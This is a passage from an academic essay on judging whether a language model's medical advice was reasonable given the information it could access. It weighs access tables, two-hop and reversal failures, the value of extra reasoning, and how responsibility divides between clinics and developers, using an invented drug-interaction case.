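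A tester can limit the rows by defining the conditions before looking at the disputed choice, then checking whether they predict the model's answers to new prompts. This is harder to do with people. The condition "description given, name wanted" passes the check. Berglund and colleagues tested each fact with ten wordings that the model had not seen in training, and it almost never gave the right answer in the untrained direction. The condition "messages with this spelling mistake" would probably fail, because the mistake is unlikely to affect the model's answers about other medicines in the same way. If the mistake did affect them that way, the condition should have its own row.

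Norby would probably say that such a test makes fragments unnecessary. He agrees that psychologists can discover when people retrieve a memory, but he thinks talk of fragments adds nothing to these discoveries. His objection matters little here, because we can apply the choice rule without deciding whether anything in the model counts as a fragment. We only need to know that, if it has to answer at once, the model can't name the chemical when a patient mentions the brand.

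Norby also points out that people can act as if something were true without believing it. If someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may go along with the description even though you know the tooth isn't gold. Models do this constantly, for example when a user asks for a story in which a poison is harmless. So acting on a claim in one condition isn't enough to show that a model believes it, which is another reason to look at the whole table first.

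### Conclusions within a single row

Bjerring and Tang object that access tables still credit agents with too much. Each row obeys the ordinary rules of probability, so an agent that is certain of some facts in a row must also be certain of everything that follows from them. If someone has a few axioms and a rule of inference available in the same condition, she must also have every theorem provable from them available, however long the proof.

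Elga and Rayo could avoid the problem by dividing the information so finely that no row contains two premises and the rule that connects them. But then nothing guarantees that the agent can draw even the most obvious conclusions, and they want to require that it can. They could also say that the agent isn't attending to the distant conclusion. Bjerring and Tang reply that one can build such conclusions entirely from sentences the agent is attending to. For example, if an agent is attending to S and W and can form "S and W", it is hard to see why it couldn't reach "W, and S and W".

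The objection matters for two-hop failures. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained knew that Russ was married to Hay and knew where Hay was born, but could not immediately say where Russ's spouse was born. The row for that question must lack at least one of these facts, because a row containing both would also contain the answer. This is a reasonable description of a model that has to find both facts in its weights.

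Counting only what the model can reach is much less reasonable when the facts are in the prompt. When Detkov and colleagues listed connections between points in the prompt, their models could name a direct neighbour but usually failed to find a point two steps away. To describe this with a coherent row, we would have to say that a model lost access to part of its prompt as soon as the question became harder. It seems more natural to say that it had the connections but failed to combine them. Wolfgang Schwarz describes chess mistakes in similar terms. When he misses that his move allows an easy checkmate, he sees his problem as one of access, not ignorance. He finds fragmentation models promising but calls them a crude simplification.

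Onofri (2025), in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, instead explains limited access by how a system processes information. He starts from a simple machine that Stalnaker described. One part registers whether a first number is odd or even, and another does the same for a second number. The two results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this until someone adds a third part that takes in both.

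Onofri then imagines a machine that has limited time to check whether one formula follows from another. It can get from the first formula to the second in time, and from the second to the third, but not from the first to the third. We can explain this by its speed without dividing its beliefs into fragments. The machine closely resembles a language model that answers at once, which has only a fixed number of layers to work with.

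Onofri also defines access in a way that a tester can apply. A system has access to a piece of information, in a given condition and for a given purpose, if it is disposed to make its behaviour depend on that information, that is, to behave in a certain way if the information is there and not otherwise. A model that warns every patient about every medicine therefore has no access to the danger of a particular medicine, at least for the purpose of giving warnings, because it would give the same warnings if the medicine were safe.

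If we replace coherent rows with this definition, we can no longer assume that the model's information in a condition forms one consistent set of probabilities, which was part of what made the choice rule attractive. This may not matter much for a single choice, because we need only the probabilities of each option's outcomes to calculate expected values. For each option, these can add up to 1 even if the model has missed something that follows from the rest of its information.

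### Information the agent should have used

The choice rule can also seem too lenient. Egan describes a friend who was watching a film at home during a thunderstorm when the power went out, so he went upstairs to check his email on his computer. He knew that the power was out and that the computer needed power, but he didn't combine the two facts, which is a kind of two-hop failure. According to the choice rule, going upstairs may have been reasonable, because he wasn't using those facts when he decided. But someone who does this will probably slap his forehead, which suggests he thinks he has been foolish and not just unlucky.

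In his comments on Elga and Rayo, Egan gives an example with more at stake. He has promised to pick up his children from school, but the promise doesn't come to mind, so he keeps working. Working maximises expected value given the information he is using, but he ought to be using the information about the promise. Egan concludes that the choice rule captures only one way of going wrong, since people can also bring the wrong information to a decision.

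Treating thinking as an option covers some of these cases. If Egan vaguely sensed that afternoon that he had forgotten something, it might have been unreasonable not to stop and think. But if nothing in his condition at the time gave him a reason to stop, he wasn't at fault under the choice rule. A model that has to answer at once may be in the same position when a patient mentions a brand.

One could reply that Egan's choice was reasonable and that the fault lies in his access table. A parent's memory should bring up such a promise around the time school ends, just as a medical adviser should be able to recall a brand's dangers when given its name. We would then judge the choice separately from how well the agent's access suits its tasks. Someone who counts everything the agent learned as evidence would fault the choice itself, even if they agreed with us about every fact in the case.

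It may be hard to see why the difference matters for a person, because she is responsible for her choices and, to some extent, her memory. With a model, the two judgements concern different people and call for different remedies. Developers largely determine the access table when they train the model, and a clinic selects a row when it decides what goes into the prompt and whether the model may reason.

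Judging whole tables raises questions that Egan leaves open. He doubts that more access is always better. If someone tends to form unreliable beliefs about a subject, it can be useful to keep those beliefs from influencing the rest of her thinking. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of novels works better if it doesn't apply the medicine in them to real patients. Egan is also unsure whether failing to use the right information is a failure of rationality or of some other kind.

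It is also unclear how to compare two tables. Egan notes that we can't simply count the fragments in which a fact appears. For a medical model, one could weight each condition by how often it occurs and how much harm a mistake there would do. If patients nearly always mention brands, a warning that the model can produce only from the chemical name would then count for little, even if it appears in dozens of rows for questions that only chemists ask.

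### At once or after reasoning

Elga and Rayo use "accessible" to mean "immediately available". This definition makes a large difference for language models. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had access to about one in 13 two-hop conclusions if we count only those it could use immediately, but to more than nine in ten if we also count those it could reach by reasoning.

Suppose a model knows which chemical a brand contains and whom that chemical endangers, but can connect the two facts only by reasoning. It recommends the brand at once to a patient with kidney disease. Whether the brand's danger was part of its evidence depends on what we count as accessible:

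| What counts as accessible | If the software made it answer at once | If it was free to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| What it can use at once | Not evidence | Not evidence |
| What it can reach with the reasoning allowed | Not evidence | Evidence |
| What it could reach with unlimited reasoning | Evidence | Evidence |

In the bottom row, access is barely limited. With unlimited time, the hacker could read the whole ordinary phone book, and a model could go through every chemical it knows. Nearly everything the model had stored would then count as evidence, along with many of its consequences. Only information that no amount of reasoning could bring out would be excluded, such as the missing link from husbands to wives in a one-layer model.

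The top row has a different drawback, which is that it excuses a model that could have found the danger in two sentences of reasoning but didn't do that reasoning. We wouldn't excuse a doctor because a well-known danger hadn't come to mind in the first second. "At once" also isn't a fixed amount of computation, since a longer prompt can let a model do more computation before it writes a word.

The middle row best fits the purpose of judging a choice by what the agent could do. The test there is what the model could have worked out in its situation, including any limit on its reasoning. This test still needs some care, because a model that is free to reason at length may reason badly. If it goes through twenty chemicals and misses the right one, the danger was accessible only in the sense that a better search would have found it. A tester can repeat the prompt many times and report how often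 the model finds the danger by reasoning, which is more informative than a yes or no.

We can also fault the hasty model without counting the danger as evidence. Even when it can't immediately connect this brand with this danger, it may have immediate access to more general facts, for example that many medicines harm people with kidney disease and that checking the ingredients often reveals a problem. Those facts may make thinking the best option, as it would be for Watson when he hears a suspiciously complicated bet. The model's mistake would then be answering without checking, which we could call unreasonable based only on what the model could access at the time.

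A model that must answer at once, without thinking first, can still choose what to say. If it can access the same general facts, the best option may be to tell the patient to ask a pharmacist before taking anything.

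## Judging a particular choice, with numbers

An invented case shows how much the standards can differ. One of a model's training documents contained the sentence "Tessarine must never be taken with K-17", and another contained "K-17 is sold as Veltrane". No document mentioned both Tessarine and Veltrane. A patient who takes Tessarine asks the model whether to treat a new complaint with Veltrane or drug N.

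Drug N would certainly bring some relief, which we value at 7. Veltrane would work better, with a value of 10, if it is safe for this patient. If it isn't, the result is −100. If p is the probability of danger, then

expected value of Veltrane = (1 − p) × 10 + p × (−100) = 10 − 110p

When the model answers at once, it doesn't connect the two sentences and puts the probability of danger at 1%. Veltrane then has an expected value of 8.9, so the model recommends it over N. If the model had combined the two facts, it would have put the probability of danger at 95%, leaving 5% for a mistake in the texts or a patient who escapes harm. Veltrane's expected value would then have been −94.5.

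### The verdict under each standard

| Standard | Probability of danger | Veltrane | N | Recommending Veltrane was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the model learned | 95% | −94.5 | 7 | Unreasonable |
| What it could use at once | 1% | 8.9 | 7 | Reasonable |
| What it could reach, reasoning switched off | 1% | 8.9 | 7 | Reasonable |
| What it could reach, free to reason | 95% | −94.5 | 7 | Unreasonable |
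| Actual outcome, patient comes to harm | – | −100 | 7 | Wrong |
| Actual outcome, patient is fine | – | 10 | 7 | Right |

Suppose the model gives 20 patients the same advice, with the same information each time, and one of them gets better. If we judge by outcomes, the advice is right for that patient and wrong for the other 19, whereas it is bad for all 20 if we judge by total evidence.

In the row for a model that is free to reason, we assume the model would have found the danger by reasoning. If it would have found the danger only some of the time, we can't put 95% in that row. It is more useful to ask whether the model should have reasoned at all, and we can answer that without counting the danger as evidence.

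We should also check the 1%, because a model's beliefs can differ from what its accessible evidence supports. Veltrane and N are equally good when 10 − 110p = 7, which makes p about 2.7%. Suppose the model can immediately recall that one medicine in 20 interacts badly with Tessarine. That supports a probability of 5% for a medicine it knows nothing else about, which lowers Veltrane's expected value to 4.5. The model should then have recommended N even if it had never read about K-17.

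### Thinking as a choice

Suppose instead that 1% is a fair estimate, and that the model can reason before it answers. The delay and computing needed to search its memory for a danger count as a loss of 0.1. The search finds a danger 60% of the time when there is one, and it never raises a false alarm.

The search helps only if Veltrane is dangerous and the model finds this out. It then recommends N, and the patient gets 7 instead of −100, a gain of 107. Using the 1% that the model started with, the expected gain is

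0.01 × 0.6 × 107 = 0.642

This is more than six times the cost, so skipping the search was a mistake. This judgment uses only the probability the model had before it found anything. The model may have been right to prefer Veltrane to N given the information it could use immediately, but thinking first was a better option than choosing either one right away.

Whether the model should have searched before answering depends on how bad the worst result could be. If it were a mild rash with a value of −5, finding the danger would gain only 12, and the search would be worth 0.01 × 0.6 × 12 = 0.072. That is less than the value lost by searching, so the model could reasonably have answered at once, even though it would have missed the same warning.

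Researchers call this quantity the value of computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. In our main example, it is 0.642 − 0.1 = 0.542. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) uses a version of Russell and Wefald's 1991 idea that an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement from a bit more thought exceeds its cost.

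We can apply this rule after a search that finds nothing. The search lowers the probability of danger from 1% to 0.4%, because it had a 60% chance of finding a danger if there were one. If later searches had the same chance, a second would be worth about 0.26 and a third 0.104, just enough to justify running it. A fourth would be worth only 0.04, so the model should stop after three. In practice it should probably stop sooner, because a search that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason.

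The standard that counts everything the model learned has an odd result here. At 95%, the model should recommend N straight away, and it should still recommend N after a search that finds nothing. The search can't change the decision, so it just wastes 0.1. Someone who holds this standard can say that the recommendation was bad, but needs another standard to say that the model should have stopped to think.

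### What could change the verdict

The 60% is the tester's figure, and the model may have expected something different. If it gave the search only a 5% chance of finding a real danger, the search would have been worth 0.0535 by the model's probabilities, and skipping it would have been reasonable. Skipping the search is a mistake only if the model expects a success rate of at least 9.3%. That is a modest expectation for a model that has often found interactions by reasoning, but a tester should check that the model has it.

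The result also depends on what we assume about false alarms. Each one makes the patient's outcome worse by 3, the difference between Veltrane and N. In our example, thinking is still worthwhile if the search raises a false alarm for fewer than about 18% of safe medicines. Gekhman and colleagues found that real models sometimes invent facts while reasoning and reach wrong answers as a result.

The 60% is invented but plausible, since it falls within the 40 to 65% recovery rate that Calderon and colleagues measured. However, they tested single facts, not dangers that a model had to work out from two facts. A tester could measure the figure for a particular model with an experiment that *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes, which randomly assigns the amount of reasoning and records how often the model gets the same question right with each amount.

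Skipping the search was the model's mistake only if it could have done otherwise. In many products, the developer or user decides whether the model reasons. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to choose between no reasoning, brief reasoning and long reasoning with the first token of its response. It learned to sort maths problems by difficulty while staying close to its original accuracy. When such a model answers at once, it has made a choice that we can judge.

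If the software forces the model to answer at once, the model can still refer the patient to a pharmacist. Suppose the time and trouble of asking count as a loss of 0.5 to the patient, and the pharmacist would catch the danger 95% of the time. The expected benefit of the referral is 0.01 × 0.95 × 107 = 1.02, about twice that loss. By this calculation, recommending Veltrane without advising the patient to ask a pharmacist was a mistake even for a model that couldn't reason.

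Current models may be bad at matching how much they reason to the stakes. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with a single limit on total reasoning for each exam. The prompt showed how many points each question was worth. The correlation between a question's points and the amount of reasoning a model spent on it was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. Models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent less reasoning on the later ones. When told to plan, they spread their reasoning more evenly but didn't direct it to the questions worth more points.

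Exam points are a weak stand-in for a patient's safety, and a model might respond more strongly to a danger of death than to 15 points. But if models do ignore the stakes, a model that skips the search when the harm is −100 probably skips it for the same reason when the harm is −5, so its choice in the second case would be reasonable only by luck.

### Where to start thinking

How well the search works depends on where the model starts. The patient's question mentions both Tessarine and Veltrane, and the training texts lead from one to the other but not back:

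| Starting point | Steps the model needs | Order in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tessarine | Tessarine → K-17 | Same |
| | K-17 → Veltrane | Same |
| Veltrane | Veltrane → K-17 | Reverse |
| | K-17 → Tessarine | Reverse |

If the model starts from Tessarine, it can recall that Tessarine must not be taken with K-17 and write that down. It can then recall that K-17 is sold as Veltrane and identify Veltrane as the medicine the patient asked about. Both steps follow the order of the training sentences. Writing "K-17" also makes it part of the model's input, so the model doesn't have to connect the two facts within its layers.

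If the model starts by trying to recall what Veltrane contains, the reversal curse stops it at the first step. It might then report no known problem with Veltrane, which would be honest but based on a search in the wrong place. Schwarz suggests in *Logical omniscience* that such failures often come from difficulty retrieving information in the format a task needs, from a memory that may be poorly indexed for it.

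A search that starts from Tessarine can also fail. Suppose the model lists K-17 among the things to avoid with Tessarine 75% of the time and, when it does, recalls the brand name 80% of the time. The search then succeeds in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of cases, the figure we used above.

Elga and Rayo apply their choice rule to what Watson should think about, as well as to whether he should think. Halfway through analysing Moriarty's bet, he can examine a new part of the sentence, return to a part he has already examined, or enjoy a childhood memory. If he thinks he will probably learn something new from the first option and won't from the other two, and he cares enough about the money, he should examine the new part.

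The model has a similar choice between starting from Tessarine and starting from Veltrane. Starting from Tessarine has a 60% chance of success and is worth 0.642, while starting from Veltrane has a 1% chance and is worth about 0.01, a tenth of the value given up by trying it. A model that could identify the better start would have no good reason to begin with Veltrane.

But a model may not know in which order it learned a fact. Suppose it thinks one of the two starts has a 60% chance of finding a real danger and the other has none, but it can't tell which is which. Each start is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 107 = 0.321, so beginning with Veltrane is reasonable. If that finds nothing, trying Tessarine is still worth about 0.32, more than three times its cost, so stopping after the first attempt would be a mistake.

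Elga and Rayo can allow us to calculate the value of thinking about K-17 even for a model that doesn't have K-17 in mind. An observer does the calculation, and can work out the value of attending to a sentence when Watson isn't attending to it. The observer must still use Watson's probabilities, so we can't call Watson unreasonable for missing a line of thought that he had no reason to expect anything from.

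This also makes the regress that arises if an agent must think about whether to think less of a problem. Elga and Rayo say that at some point one has to choose an option without weighing up the process that led to it. The model that Kassenaar and colleagues trained does roughly this when it picks its first token. We can judge the habit by its results without requiring further deliberation.

### Stating the danger and recommending the medicine anyway

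So far we have assumed that the model would recommend N once it had found the danger, but models don't always act on what they have worked out. If a model wrote in its chain of thought that Veltrane contains K-17 and is dangerous with Tessarine, and then recommended Veltrane, both sides of the dispute about evidence could agree that it chose badly, because Veltrane was worth −94.5 by the information it had written down.

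The clearest measurements come from a simple gambling task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown payouts. They told it to score each button by a standard method that adds a bonus for rarely tried buttons, and then to act on the scores. The model identified the highest-scoring button 87% of the time, but even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It more often chose the best of the buttons it had already tried, 58% of the time by one figure in the paper and 64% by another.

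*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats the test with three buttons and a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. This model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps. It chose the right button 41.6% of the time, not much better than the 33% expected from random picks. Further training raised these figures to 16.5% and 50.3%.

The gambling task may exaggerate the problem for other decisions because it tests whether a model will try something unfamiliar, which recommending N over Veltrane doesn't require. Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 came close to the best possible strategy if it first tried every button once. They tested only small and medium-sized models, though they expect the findings to carry over to larger ones. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning reduced the gap.

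A medical test found a larger gap, but it is harder to interpret. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) tested six models on whether statements about patients followed from the patients' records. In one example, a woman with severe kidney disease is taking a high dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the statement is that the drug will improve her blood sugar and protect her kidneys. The right answer is that her record contradicts this, because the dose is dangerous for her. The models averaged 4% on questions like this, which combine a drug, a dose and a condition. Nearly all of them answered correctly when asked directly whether the dose was dangerous because of her kidneys.

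The 4% may partly reflect how the answers were marked. In one model's answer, metformin is commonly used for blood sugar but isn't known to protect the kidneys, so the record neither supports nor contradicts the statement. That answer omits the danger, but it isn't absurd. OpenAI's o3 scored zero on these questions, with and without instructions to reason step by step, which suggests that its interpretation of the task differed from the researchers'. The test also had only ten examples of each type.

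Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked inside a model for warnings that didn't appear in its answers. They gave 400 messages about patients to Qwen 2.5 7B. Of these, 144 described a hazard such as a drug interaction, and the model flagged 45% of the hazards. A probe trained on the model's internal states gave a hazardous message a higher score than a harmless one in 98.2% of possible pairs.

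These percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure a gap between knowledge and action. The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Doctors had written 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patients. A program that could only tell invented messages from real ones would correctly rank about 83% of pairs of one hazardous and one harmless message, counting ties as half. Steering the model's internal states towards giving warnings didn't help much. Basu and colleagues' best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards and disrupted 6% of the correct detections.

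*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents in simple grid worlds, where a model's internal states often reflected its situation more reliably than its moves did. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed that reasoning. This suggests that a written chain of thought can guide a choice even when information elsewhere in the model does not. To judge the advice about Veltrane, we should therefore look first at what the model wrote before giving it. A warning in that text counts heavily against the recommendation, much more than a warning that only a probe can find.

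### How the judgement can go wrong

An investigator who finds the two training sentences after the patient is in hospital and puts them side by side has already combined the facts, which the model didn't do. This makes it easy to think that the model should have identified the danger. Similarly, when someone explains the checkmate that Schwarz missed, none of the steps is new to him.

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to have people judge the recommendation without knowing what happened to the patient. Another is to look at all similar recommendations, because we can't tell from one complaint whether the model's probabilities were accurate. If the model gave a 1% probability of danger to each of 1,000 patients, we should expect about 10 of them to come to harm even if its probabilities are accurate. If 50 do, the real risk was about 5%, well above the 2.7% at which N becomes the better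 choice.

A tester can also give away the missing item without noticing. Suppose we want to know whether the model could have found the danger from the patient's question:

| Test prompt | What it gives away | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I take K-17 with Tessarine?" | The chemical | The model can recall the warning |
| "Is K-17 sold as Veltrane?" | The chemical and the link | It can recall or recognise the brand name |
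| "Does Veltrane interact with Tessarine?" | That there may be an interaction | It can find the danger when told to look |
| "I take Tessarine. Should I take Veltrane or N?" | Nothing | It can find the danger in the patient's situation |

A model could pass the first three tests and fail the last. In Elga and Rayo's crossword example, a solver who has just heard the word "dreamt" is in a different choice condition from one who hasn't, and has different information available. Mentioning K-17 changes the model's choice condition in the same way. Jullien and colleagues' direct questions have this problem too, because they state the danger and only ask the model to confirm it.

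A test with reasoning switched on can't show what a model could reach with it off, or vice versa, and the amount of text matters as well as its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think" repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated phrase contained no information, like the filler numbers that raised scores on two-hop questions. Very long stretches of it helped less than moderate ones. A fair test therefore has to use the same reasoning setting and match the length of the original reasoning.

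Repeated attempts can also mislead. If a model finds the danger in only 5% of attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance of finding it in the single answer the patient got.

### Judging the people who trained and deployed the model

We can use the same calculation to judge a clinic's choice to switch reasoning off. Suppose its records show that about one in 100 patients asks about a dangerous combination, and its tests show that reasoning would catch 60% of these. With the values in our example, reasoning would cost 100 over 1,000 patients and prevent an expected loss of 642. If the clinic knew this and switched reasoning off anyway, it made a mistake, even if the model gave the best advice it could without reasoning.

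If the worst harm were −5, the same calculation would give reasoning a downside of 100 and a benefit of 72, so switching it off would be reasonable. A patient could still have a bad reaction that reasoning would have prevented, but that wouldn't necessarily mean the model or the clinic had chosen badly.

A clinic can also do things that the model can't, such as check every recommendation against a database of interactions. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) argues that clinical systems must do this for safety questions. It tested five versions of Qwen 2.5 on 1,800 facts about drugs and diseases. The largest version was 18.3 percentage points more accurate than the smallest on which diseases a drug treats, but only 5 points more accurate on which conditions make a drug unsafe. If other models are similar, a clinic that buys a larger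 model and sees better answers about treatments can't assume that the model's warnings have improved as much.

The developer's earlier choices need a separate judgement. Adding the sentence "Veltrane contains K-17" to the training texts might have let the model start from either medicine. But a developer who trains a model on billions of documents can't check the order of every fact in them, and it would be unfair to blame the developer for missing this sentence just because we now know it mattered. It would be fairer to judge the developer on whether it tested how often the model fails to go from brand names to chemicals, and whether it told clinics what it found.

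These verdicts can differ in either direction. If a clinic let the model reason, tested it carefully and had good grounds to trust it, the clinic chose reasonably, but the model may still have chosen poorly by skipping a search that was worth making. If the clinic forced an immediate answer and left no room for a referral, the clinic chose badly, but the model may have chosen as well as it could. The clinic is therefore responsible for its own choice whether or not the model's advice was reasonable.
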